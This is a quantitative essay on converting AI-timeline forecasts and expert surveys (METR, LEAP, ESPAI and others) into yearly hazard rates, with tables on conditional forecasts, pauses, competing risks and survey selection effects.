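A constant hazard does not account for that reaction. At a rate of 0.38 a year, the chance that TED-AI has not arrived by January 2035 is 4.6%, and at 0.92 it is 0.06%. In August, Halstead gave a 20% chance that even the Automated Coder, a much easier target, would not exist by then. The METR report is a good reason to lower that 20%, but lowering it to 4.6% would require evidence about five times as likely if the milestone arrives by 2035 as if it does not. Lowering it to 0.06% would require evidence about 450 times as likely. At the lower rate, the chance that TED-AI has not arrived by the end of 2050 is 1 in 9,000, compared with the 6% that Kokotajlo gave in December 2025.

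The effect on the funder is large. The table gives the weight of a benefit due 10 or 30 years after November 2026. The last two rows switch to a hazard of 10% a year, roughly Kokotajlo's earlier rate for the two decades after 2030.

| Assumption | 35% before 2028: year 10 | Year 30 | 65% before 2028: year 10 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term rate for ever | 2.3% | 0.001% | 0.01% | Below 0.001% |
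| Near-term rate until the end of 2028, then 10% a year | 20% | 2.7% | 6% | 0.9% |
| Near-term rate until the end of 2027, then 10% a year | 27% | 3.6% | 14% | 2.0% |

All three assumptions are consistent with the November forecast, but using its lower figure, the values they give a benefit in year 10 differ by a factor of about ten. The weights in the first row would make nearly any long-term project look worthless, even though the forecast covers only 14 months. The middle row is probably the most reasonable, because a milestone that isn't reached by the end of 2027 may be reached soon after. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says it would be "surprising to me but not shocking" if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He adds that small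 differences in acceleration can move the date a lot, so a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 is a bad plan.

The near-term rate is in dispute because it depends on how many steps remain. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, backs away from an earlier post that had largely confirmed METR's findings, and points out that those findings concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, which may depend on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data in other fields. Mowshowitz expects the step to be quick because a company could use its automated researchers to build better AI.

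A two-step calculation with invented rates shows how much the chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on the hazard of the second step. Suppose the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives with a hazard of 1 a year, which gives it a 68% chance before 2028. If TED-AI then follows with a hazard of 2 a year, an average wait of six months, the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 46%, in the middle of the November range. If it follows with a hazard of 0.1 a year, an average wait of ten years, the chance is 4%. In that case the overall hazard of TED-AI never rises above 0.1 a year, because it cannot exceed the hazard of the slower step. Tadepalli says that METR's report should not change the mind of anyone who already expected AI progress to hit a ceiling before superintelligence. That is right about the second step, but such a person should still expect the first step sooner than before.

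### When one rate is enough

A constant rate is adequate if the interval rates are similar over the period that matters for the decision. In Lifland's December 2025 forecast, they are similar enough for a short project but not for a long one. The forecast's median implies a constant rate of 10.7% a year. At that rate, the chance that the Automated Coder has not arrived after three years is 73%, close to the 75% given by the interval rates. After 30 years, the constant rate gives 4% and the interval rates give 24%, so a funder who used the constant rate to value benefits 30 years away would undervalue them about sixfold.

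Kokotajlo's forecast from around the same time has shorter timelines, but a constant annual rate comes closer to fitting it over the whole period. A constant 14% a year gives a 3% chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2050, compared with his 6%. The chance of reaching year 15 without TED-AI is 12% with the constant rate and 17% with the interval rates. Many decisions would be the same with either.

A single rate can also be inaccurate over a short period. In the two-step example with the quick second step, the 46% chance before 2028 implies a constant hazard of 0.54 a year, and so a 13% chance of TED-AI in the first three months. The two-step curve gives 5%, because the Superhuman AI Researcher has to come first. A monthly model should not spread the November forecast evenly over its 14 months.

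When a forecast states only one point, there are no intervals to compare, so the user can run the model with the Weibull at k = 0.5, 1 and 2, keeping the median fixed, and see whether the decision changes. For a forecast of a few years that rests on current trends, a curve with a peak and a long tail is a better guess than any of these three, but the user will have to take the rate for later years from another forecast.

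## Allowing for non-arrival, pauses and other conditions

Some forecasts are conditional, for instance on nothing disrupting science or on AGI arriving this century. Converting the date while ignoring the condition gives the wrong rate. In the largest recent example, this mistake raises the annual rate from 2.1% to 2.9%.

### A median that assumes arrival

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. It also asked in what year this would happen, assuming it does.

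AGI here is LEAP's commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. (A footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI differently, as outperforming top humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That demands more skill but sets no limit on cost.)

The median answer to the first question was 80%. For the second, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These three figures assume that the panel agrees before 2100, so a user has to multiply each probability by 80%. The last column gives the hazard between each date and the previous one, starting from 2026.

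| Date | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance after multiplying by 80% | Interval rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% |

The institute's headline reported a median forecast of 2050, which makes the condition easy to miss. An unconditional 50% chance by 2050 would imply 2.9% a year. The correct chance is 40%, which implies 2.1% a year, and the probability reaches 50% only in about 2057. A funder who missed the condition would count a benefit due in 2056 at 42% of its value instead of 53% (51% with the interval rates). The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80% but had a conditional median of 2047, so their correct rate is 2.4% a year, and missing the condition would raise it to 3.3%.

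Converting the conditional column interval by interval is no better. It gives 2.2% a year up to 2039, then 3.7%, then 4.6%. After 2065 the hazard has to rise without limit as 2100 approaches, because the column assumes AGI arrives by then. The rise comes from that assumption rather than from anyone's view of AI in the 2090s.

Multiplying the medians is only an approximation, because the institute took the median of each answer separately and the product need not match any one panelist's forecast. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 90%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 60%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives 54%, 16% and 15% for AGI by 2050, with a median of 16% and a mean of 28%.

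The shortcut is exact if ranking the panelists by how sure they are of arrival gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. The two rankings seem likely to be similar, so 40% is probably not far off, but confirming that would require the panelists' individual answers.

### Asking what a panel will say

The LEAP question is about whether the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. An earlier, broadly similar LEAP question led to a public correction.

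In the survey's first wave, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match in 2030. The average expert's figure for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard also thought the slowest scenario was too fast, since it had household robots unloading dishwashers by 2030, and suspected that it biased answers towards rapid progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower than the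 slow scenario, and that some people believed AI had already reached that scenario.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far a vote share and a probability can differ. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 13 to choose it if it doesn't. The average is about 21 panelists, or 37% of the panel. (titotal's own figure is 35%.) The institute scored answers by squared error, under which this average is the best answer to give.

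The same example is more worrying in reverse. An expert with that view of the panel who answered 23% would have to believe that rapid progress had almost no chance, because 13 of 57 is already 23%. Someone who treated the 23% as a probability and counted five years to the end of 2030 would calculate a hazard of 5.2% a year for a forecaster whose real figure was close to zero.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It still defended asking about the panel, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct forecast, but they could score a forecast of the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the format separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what that expert thinks others will conclude, and said the criticism had no large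 effect on the report's results.

titotal accepted the point about scoring but not the one about stubborn experts. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. It would take at least two questions to tell them apart, one about AI and one about the panel. titotal also suspects that many respondents simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, and one superforecaster admitted to having done so.

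The 2026 question on AGI avoids the first problem, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree and not for the size of the majority. What remains is the chance that the majority is wrong. Let P be the stated probability, a the chance that most panelists agree if AGI exists, and b the chance that they agree if it does not. The probability p that AGI exists is then

p = (P − b)/(a − b)

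With a at 90% and b at 5%, a stated 40% becomes 41%, and a stated 80% becomes 88%. These corrections are small enough to ignore next to the disagreement between surveys. A delay in recognising AGI would have a similar effect. If the panel needs three years to decide, the 40% is the probability that AGI arrives by 2047, and the rate is 2.4% a year instead of 2.1%. The institute plans to run LEAP only until 2028, so the panel whose verdict the panelists were predicting may never meet.

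### A chance of "never"

A constant hazard rate, however low, makes arrival certain eventually, so it cannot represent the belief that there is a 25% chance transformative AI never arrives.

The solution is to split the possible futures into two groups. Let π be the share in which the milestone never arrives, and let the others have a constant hazard r:

S(t) = π + (1 − π)e^(−rt)

Medical statisticians call this a cure model, because it was made for patients of whom some never relapse. To find r from a forecast of F within T years, divide F by 1 − π, which gives the probability among the futures where the milestone does arrive, and convert that as usual:

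r = −ln(1 − F/(1 − π))/T

For a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years and a 25% chance of never, F/(1 − π) is 66.7% and r is 5.5% a year. The overall hazard is lower than r because a quarter of the futures have no hazard, and it falls as years pass without arrival. After 20 such years, "never" accounts for 25 of the remaining 50 percentage points, so its probability has risen to one half.

The table keeps the forecast at 50% within 20 years and varies only the chance of never.

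| Chance of never | r | Overall hazard at the start | Overall hazard in year 30 | Weight of a benefit in year 10 | Year 30 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 71% | 35% | 3% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 70% | 37% | 12% |
| 25% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 68% | 39% | 25% |
| 40% | 9.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 64% | 44% | 40% |

For a project whose benefits arrive within 30 years, the chance that transformative AI never arrives hardly matters, because all four curves pass through the same point in year 20. For a project that lasts a century, it matters more than anything else in the forecast. Someone who thinks AI may never arrive also ends up with a higher rate in the early years than someone who is sure it will. Both put a 50% chance on arrival in the first 20 years, but the sceptic expects AI to arrive in fewer possible futures, so it has to arrive sooner in those.

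The share π cannot exceed the probability that the forecast has not assigned by its last date. For LEAP this is 20%, which includes AGI that arrives after 2100 and AGI that most of the panel refuses to recognise, as well as AGI that never arrives.

If a user treats the whole 20% as "never", r comes out at 2.9% a year, the same number as in the misreading. Here the rate is valid, but only for futures in which AGI arrives. The resulting curve fits poorly, giving 71% by 2100 instead of 80%. The interval rates are better up to 2100, and the user doesn't have to decide how much of the 20% is "never" until after that date. Continuing at 2.0% a year shrinks the remaining 20% to less than 3% by 2200, but if half of it is "never", the survival probability always stays above 10%.

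### Events that would prevent arrival

In the HLMI question, Grace and colleagues excluded one cause of non-arrival, a major disruption of science. The implied 2.9% a year is therefore conditional on no such disruption, and a user who wants the real-world chance of HLMI has to account for that risk.

Let h be the hazard of AI and c the hazard of events that would rule it out for good, and suppose the two are independent. AI arrives in a short interval at time t only if neither event has happened before, which has a probability of e^(−(h + c)t). Multiplying this by h and adding up over all the intervals until T gives

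Chance of AI by T = h/(h + c) · (1 − e^(−(h + c)T))

The second factor is the chance that either event happens by T, and the first is the fraction of those cases in which AI comes first.

If h is 2.9% and c is 1%, the chance of HLMI within 24 years is 45%, compared with 50% without the competing hazard. The disruption comes first in 16% of futures, and neither has happened by then in the remaining 39%. Over an unlimited time, HLMI arrives in 74% of futures and never arrives in 26%. The chance of "never" follows from the two hazards, so nobody has to estimate it separately.

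Disruption makes AI less likely, but a disruption bad enough to stop AI research would probably also end the old trends in income and health. If so, a benefit in year 30 counts only if neither transformative AI nor such a disruption has happened by then, and its weight in the funder's discounting drops from 42% to 31%.

A related mistake is to count disruption twice. Suppose an unconditional forecast gives a 45% chance of AI within 24 years, which converts directly to 2.5% a year. If the user's model also includes a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, its chance of AI over the same period falls to 40%. This is too low, because the forecasters' 45% already allowed for catastrophe. The same mistake can happen with the LEAP forecast, since its question does not ask panelists to set catastrophe aside. A model with its own catastrophe rate needs the hazard conditional on no catastrophe, which is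 2.9% a year in this example.

The formula can also be used to test whether the FAOL dates are later because the FAOL question has no condition about disruption. To move the 50% date from 2047 to 2116, c would have to be about 2.9% a year, as high as the hazard of HLMI itself. Even then, the formula would give a 28% chance by 2037, compared with 10% in the FAOL forecast. Few researchers can have had such a high risk in mind, so the missing condition explains little of the gap.

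Finding a value for c is harder than using it. Survey estimates of extinction risk, one possible source, can depend heavily on the answer format. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which respondents who answered in percent gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave 1 in 15 million. Even the 5% comes to only 0.07% a year, which would lower the 50% chance of HLMI by less than half a percentage point. A value of c as high as 1% must therefore mainly reflect other risks, such as a permanent ban or a collapse from which research never recovers.

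The independence assumption is also doubtful. A war over AI or a ban on it becomes more likely as the technology gets closer, so c may rise along with h. A single value of c would then overstate the risk in the early years and understate it later.

### Pauses

A temporary pause postpones AI without ruling it out, so it does not belong in c. If a pause of D years starts now and stops all progress, the hazard is zero until the pause ends and then returns to its old value:

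S(t) = e^(−h(t − D)), for t later than D

The chance that AI has not arrived by a given later date is therefore e^(hD) times what it would have been. At a rate of 2.9% a year, a one-year pause multiplies that chance by about 1.03. The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, implied near-term rates of 0.38 to 0.92 a year. While those rates last, a one-year pause multiplies the chance by 1.5 to 2.5.

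*Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (Oscar, 2026) removes the condition from that forecast. A panel at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, estimated how likely deliberate slowing, voluntary or imposed, was to delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. The panel put the chance of a delay of a year or more at 19%. Oscar drew arrival dates from a distribution that matches the November forecast and added to each a delay drawn from the panel's answers.

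The average delay was about eight months and the median about four. Adding the delays made the median date of TED-AI seven to nine months later, depending on whose forecast Oscar started from. So for a quick adjustment, it is better to shift the curve by the average delay than by the median, which leaves out most of the effect of rare long pauses.

The likelihood of those long pauses is the least certain part. The panelists' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would turn into a two-year one ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would also agree to slow down. Multiplying these estimates by the pooled 19% gives a 3% to 15% chance of a delay of two years or more.

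Oscar's calculation treats pauses as equally likely whether AI is near or far. Oscar doubts this, expecting that longer timelines would give governments more time to pass laws. Four forecasters on the panel put the chance that the US government would impose at least a month's delay at 25–30%, and four put it at 55–70%. The lower group tended to have the shortest timelines, which gives Oscar's doubt some support. If that pattern is right, most of the delay falls in futures where AI was already going to arrive late. The near-term rate then falls less than Oscar's adjustment implies, and the distribution's tail grows longer.

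Some delay may be double counted here as well. Some panelists thought existing safety measures might already have locked in a month of delay. The November forecast, as Oscar reads it, assumes about as much slowing as in the recent past, so it may already include part of that month.

A long-term funder who mistakes a pause for a permanent ban will give distant benefits far too much weight. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, a benefit in year 30 has a weight of 5.0%. A 19% chance of a two-year pause raises the weight to 5.2%, while a 19% chance that AI never arrives raises it to 23%. A pause that governments keep renewing would fall in between, and a model can represent it as a long delay with some chance of never ending. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, the hazard may be higher afterward, which would make the 5.2% slightly too high.

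## Implied yearly rates across surveys from 2012 to 2026

If a user handles the start year, the shape and the conditions in the same way for every survey, the differences that remain come from the surveys themselves. The rates below follow one recipe:

1. Count whole years from the year in which the respondents answered.
2. Use the stated probability nearest to 50%.
3. Remove any condition whose own probability the survey measured.
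4. Assume a constant hazard.

The third step changes only the LEAP figure. Some of the older surveys told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed but did not ask how likely that was, so their rates are probably a little too high relative to LEAP's.

The oldest figures come from a poll of four groups of experts between November 2012 and May 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the poll. The figures for the second ESPAI come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Hadshar summarises the AGI forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people who had answered short-range questions accurately in earlier tournaments. Hadshar also lists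 forecasts made at about the same time by Metaculus users and by Samotsvety, a team of forecasters.

| Year | Respondents | Milestone | Stated forecast | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 experts polled by Müller and Bostrom | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 50% by 2040 | 2.5% |
| 2016 | 259 machine-learning researchers (ESPAI) | HLMI | 50% within 45 years | 1.5% |
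| 2019 | 289 machine-learning researchers | Machines beat the median paid human at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 50% by 2060 | 1.7% |
| 2022 | 461 machine-learning researchers (ESPAI) | HLMI | 50% within 37 years | 1.9% |
| 2022 | About 30 superforecasters (tournament) | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 74.8% by 2100 | 1.8% |
| 2022 | 5 AI experts (tournament) | The same | 46% by 2050 | 2.2% |
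| 2022 | Metaculus users | The stronger of the site's two versions of AGI | 50% by 2040 | 3.9% |
| 2023 | Samotsvety | A system passes a demanding Turing test against a very able human | 63% by 2050 | 3.7% |
| 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers (ESPAI) | HLMI | 50% by 2047 | 2.9% |
| 2023 | 774 AI researchers (ESPAI) | FAOL | 50% by 2116 | 0.75% |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | AI can fully automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | 50% by 2033 | 9.9% |
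| Spring 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI, as judged by the panel | 40% by 2050 | 2.1% |

The rows before 2025 show how opinion differed and changed. A model that starts in 2026 should use a rate from a newer forecast if one exists for a suitable milestone.

Two rows required a judgement about which forecast to use. The superforecasters also gave a 20.5% chance by 2050, which implies only 0.8% a year, but the table uses their 74.8% forecast because it is slightly nearer to 50%. LEAP's 40% chance by 2050 and 60% chance by 2065 are equally near to 50%. The table uses the 2050 forecast, and the 2065 forecast would give 2.3% a year.

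Other surveys from 2026 have findings that cannot be converted directly into yearly rates. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to the technology, and believe theirs is the largest such survey so far. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That finding is relevant to the chance of a pause but includes no date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years. If "expect" means a probability above 50% and "a few" means three to five years,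 the typical respondent's rate is at least 14% to 23% a year, but both definitions are guesses.

### Who answered

The two 2026 surveys in the table took place within months of each other, but one implies an annual rate almost five times as high as the other. The 59 safety leaders attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting about risks to humanity's survival, and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The middle half of them gave 50% dates between 2031 and 2036, which imply annual rates from 13.9% down to 6.9%.

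Different definitions of AGI probably do not explain the gap. The safety leaders' definition included physical jobs, which LEAP's leaves out, and several of the leaders said this made their dates later. One would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since it requires a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals, but that seems unlikely to explain a factor of five.

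Selection is a better explanation. One critic of the survey pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, so a survey of the field's leaders will find early dates. Another critic thought the guest list favoured one circle of like-minded people, and that essays circulated before the meeting had influenced the answers. An organiser accepted the point about the guest list but doubted that the essays had much effect, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The essays were also mostly about priorities, so they are a weaker reason to doubt the dates than the guest list is. The 9.9% is useful for understanding what people in AI safety are planning for, but it is little evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

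The same problem affects the 2012–13 poll. Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people, and 170 replied. The table lists their four groups separately and counts from the year each group answered.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median 50% date | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 1.9% |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 2.5% |
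| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 1.9% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 1.9% |

The headline rate of 2.5% is really the rate for attendees of the AGI conferences, who were the most likely to respond and supplied 42% of the replies. The other three groups have little else in common, but each has a rate of 1.9%. Müller and Bostrom had organised the philosophy conference and one of the AGI conferences, and they link the higher response rates in those groups to the attendees knowing them.

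A different audience could have given a much lower rate. Müller and Bostrom also report a vote at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting. Of 123 people, 41% thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years.

ESPAI avoids hand-picking respondents by inviting authors from large conferences. In 2016, its organisers wrote to 1,634 authors and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares the people who replied with a sample of those who did not, and finds only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. Among those who replied, however, the 50% date was 30 years away for researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America. These dates imply yearly rates of 2.3% and 0.9%, so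 a conference with a different mix of authors would have produced a different overall estimate. Citations and seniority made no clear difference to the dates.

In 2022, 738 of about 4,271 people replied, or 17%. A reader of the results asked whether the prominent logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about AI, had attracted people who already shared its views. The survey team had no way to measure that.

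Of the tournament's 169 participants, only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 of the 89 experts answered the AGI question. Only five of the experts who answered specialised in AI, so their median can change a lot if one person changes their mind. But the experts from all fields together gave 45.5% by 2050, which also implies 2.2% a year, so the expert rate does not depend on those five alone.

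### What they were forecasting

Surveys do not always give earlier dates for easier targets. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* used an easier target than ESPAI's HLMI, and its 50% date was 2060. When the 2019 team reanalysed the 2016 answers with its own method, the 50% date for HLMI was 2058. Both dates imply an annual probability of about 1.7%.

Respondents may pay little attention to whether a definition says "all" or "almost all". Or they may have become more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, cancelling the effect of the easier target. Either way, the result makes it less likely that the safety leaders gave early dates because of the 90% threshold.

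On Metaculus, the definition of AGI mattered more. On 31 October 2022, the median date was 2028 for the site's weaker version of AGI and 2040 for the stronger one, implying yearly rates of 11.6% and 3.9%, though different users may have answered the two questions. The medians can also move fast. One tournament team noted that the date for AGI had moved 15 years earlier, to 2042, within a few months in 2022. Counted from 2022, this raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.5%. Citations of a Metaculus figure therefore need to include the exact question and date.

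Definitions made the largest difference in a questionnaire that participants filled in after the tournament. They gave probabilities of AGI and of transformative AI by 2070. *AGI* now meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation by other means. *Transformative AI* meant that the world's economic output in some year would be more than 15% above its highest earlier level. The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports, with rates counted from 2022.

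| Group | AGI by 2070 | Rate per year | Transformative AI by 2070 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 0.29% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| All experts | 25% | 0.60% | 16% | 0.36% |
| AI experts | 20% | 0.46% | 15% | 0.34% |

If we assume a constant hazard between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' tournament forecasts imply about a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, compared with 13% in the questionnaire.

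Some of the gap may come from the respondents, since 78 superforecasters filled in the questionnaire and only about 30 had forecast AGI in the tournament. The questionnaire also had no incentives for accuracy and no discussion between forecasters. ChatGPT's release while the questionnaire was open should, if anything, have raised the answers. So the definition probably explains much of the difference. The definition matters because economic growth is close to what the funder cares about. The funder would count a benefit due in year 30 at 98% of its value using the superforecasters' rate of 0.08% a year, at 90% using the experts' 0.36%, and at 57% using the HLMI rate from the same year's ESPAI.

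However, AI could make past trends in health and income useless as a guide to the future without ever producing a year of 15% growth. The growth-based rates are therefore better treated as a lower bound on the yearly probability of transformative AI than as an estimate of it.

### How the organisers combined the answers

The 50% date depends less on the method of analysis than on the definitions and the respondents. The first ESPAI averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and got 2061. The 2019 team fitted a curve to each person's answers, took the median of each of the curve's two parameters, and got 2058 from the same data. This raises the implied yearly rate from 1.5% to 1.7%.

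The two methods differ more at dates far from the 50% date. The 2019 method gives a steeper curve, which *Forecasting AI Progress* partly attributes to the gamma distribution, because it treats eventual arrival as certain even for people who think it may never happen. The paper uses the method because there is evidence from other forecasting research that it is more accurate, and because extreme answers affect it less.

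Using the mean date instead of the median gives a much lower yearly rate. In the 2012–13 poll, the median 50% date was 2040, but the mean was 2081, which implies 1.0% a year. Respondents could choose years up to 5000 but none before 2012, so extreme answers could only make the mean later.

Müller and Bostrom also left out everyone who ticked "never", which was seven people for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. If we count "never" as later than any year, the median for the 50% date moves to about the 52nd percentile of the dates given, so it would hardly change. The median for the 90% date moves to the 60th percentile, so the published date of 2075 is too early and any rate based on it is too high.

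### Three rounds of ESPAI

ESPAI is the best evidence on how opinion changed over time, because its organisers repeated nearly the same questions and combined the answers in the same way. Grace and colleagues list the dates from all three rounds. Each cell below gives the date and the yearly rate it implies, counting from the year of the survey.

| Round | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL |
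|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 (1.2%) | 2061 (1.5%) | 2036 (0.53%) | 2138 (0.57%) |
| 2022 | 2029 (1.5%) | 2060 (1.8%) | 2050 (0.38%) | 2164 (0.49%) |
| 2023 | 2027 (2.6%) | 2047 (2.9%) | 2037 (0.75%) | 2116 (0.75%) |

(The 2022 report put the 50% date for HLMI at 2059. Better data cleaning later moved it to 2060, and the rate from 1.9% to 1.8%.)

The expected date of HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time that passed between the surveys. The implied yearly rate rose by about a fifth, mainly because the expected date was closer.

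The 10% column shows that the yearly rate can rise even when the forecast date moves later. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 in the first round and by 2027 in the third. The first date was nine years away at the time of the survey and the second was four years away, so the rate more than doubled.

The change from 2022 to 2023 was much larger, with the HLMI rate rising by almost 60% in little more than a year. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds. A change in the sample is unlikely to be the cause, because the choice of conferences made almost no difference to the HLMI date in 2023. The mix of question wordings does not explain the rise either, because the wait fell by 12 years under both wordings, from 29 to 17 years under one and from 46 to 34 under the other.

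The FAOL forecast moved in the other direction between 2016 and 2022, from 2138 to 2164, then moved 48 years earlier in 2023. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, and 202 in 2022, so the first change could easily be noise. The second is harder to dismiss as noise because Grace and colleagues tested it for the fixed-probabilities wording and found it statistically significant.

Forecasts for narrow milestones moved less than those for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers in 2023 expected 21 sooner and 11 later, and the average date moved one year earlier. The new systems seem to have changed researchers' views about human-level AI more than their views about particular tasks.

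Following the same people over time isolates the effect of time even better. The 2019 team contacted the 352 researchers from 2016 again and matched 49 people's answers to the same HLMI question. Their 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, which lowered the implied yearly rate from 1.5% to 1.2%. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, but it is some evidence that the later rise in rates had not begun by 2019. The 2019 team's respondents did expect some narrow milestones much sooner. For example, the date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034.

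Müller and Bostrom mention a suspicion that predictions of human-level AI always cluster around 25 years ahead. A group with that habit would have an implied rate of 2.8% in every survey, regardless of the state of AI. The researchers' forecasts for HLMI do not fit this pattern well, since they range from 24 to 45 years ahead, and their forecasts for FAOL are far longer. But the 2023 forecast of 24 years for HLMI is close enough to 25 that the implied rate of 2.9% is not reliable as a measurement.

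LEAP's 2.1% is lower than the 2023 ESPAI rate, but this does not mean that expectations fell, because the two surveys differ in their respondents, definitions, conditions and methods of combining answers. Both 2026 surveys in the table, including LEAP, also predate METR's November 2026 report on the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz describes many people reconsidering their timelines because of that report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. If 2030 is Patel's median, the implied rate is 17% a year. People who change their minds in public are a selected group too, so their statements cannot replace another round of a large survey.

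### Using another point on the curve

The recipe uses one point from each forecast, and choosing a different point would change the ranking. The table compares the rates implied by the earliest available point, the point nearest 50%, and the latest point.

| Forecast | Earliest point | Nearest 50% | Latest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012–13 | 1.1% (10% by 2022) | 2.5% | 3.7% (90% by 2075) |
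| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.13% (1% by 2030) | 1.8% | 1.8% (74.8% by 2100) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 1.2% (9% by 2030) | 2.2% | 2.6% (87% by 2100) |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | 5.3% (31% by 2030) | 3.7% | 2.2% (81% by 2100) |
| ESPAI, HLMI, 2023 | 2.6% (10% by 2027) | 2.9% | 1.8% (80% by 2110) |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | 7.2% (25% by 2030) | 9.9% | – |
| LEAP, 2026 | 1.7% (20% by 2039) | 2.1% | 2.2% (80% by 2100) |

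Samotsvety's rate is higher than that of the tournament's AI experts at the point nearest 50%, but lower at 2100. ESPAI 2023's HLMI rate is higher than LEAP's in every column except the last, where it is lower because ESPAI averages probabilities, which keeps a long tail of sceptics. The 2012–13 poll's 50% date implies a much higher rate than the 1.5% from ESPAI 2016, but its 10% date implies slightly less than ESPAI 2016's 1.2%.

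The superforecasters' rank changes the most depending on which figure is used. On the recipe's figure of 1.8%, they look similar to the machine-learning researchers of the same year. On their 2050 figure of 0.8%, they look twice as sceptical, and on their 2030 figure they are the most sceptical group in the table by a wide margin. No single rate represents their view, because their hazard rises from 0.13% a year before 2030 to 1.1% between 2030 and 2050 and 2.3% after that. The 1.8% can be checked against a separate tournament question about when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests. The superforecasters' median answer was 2060, which also gives 1.8%.

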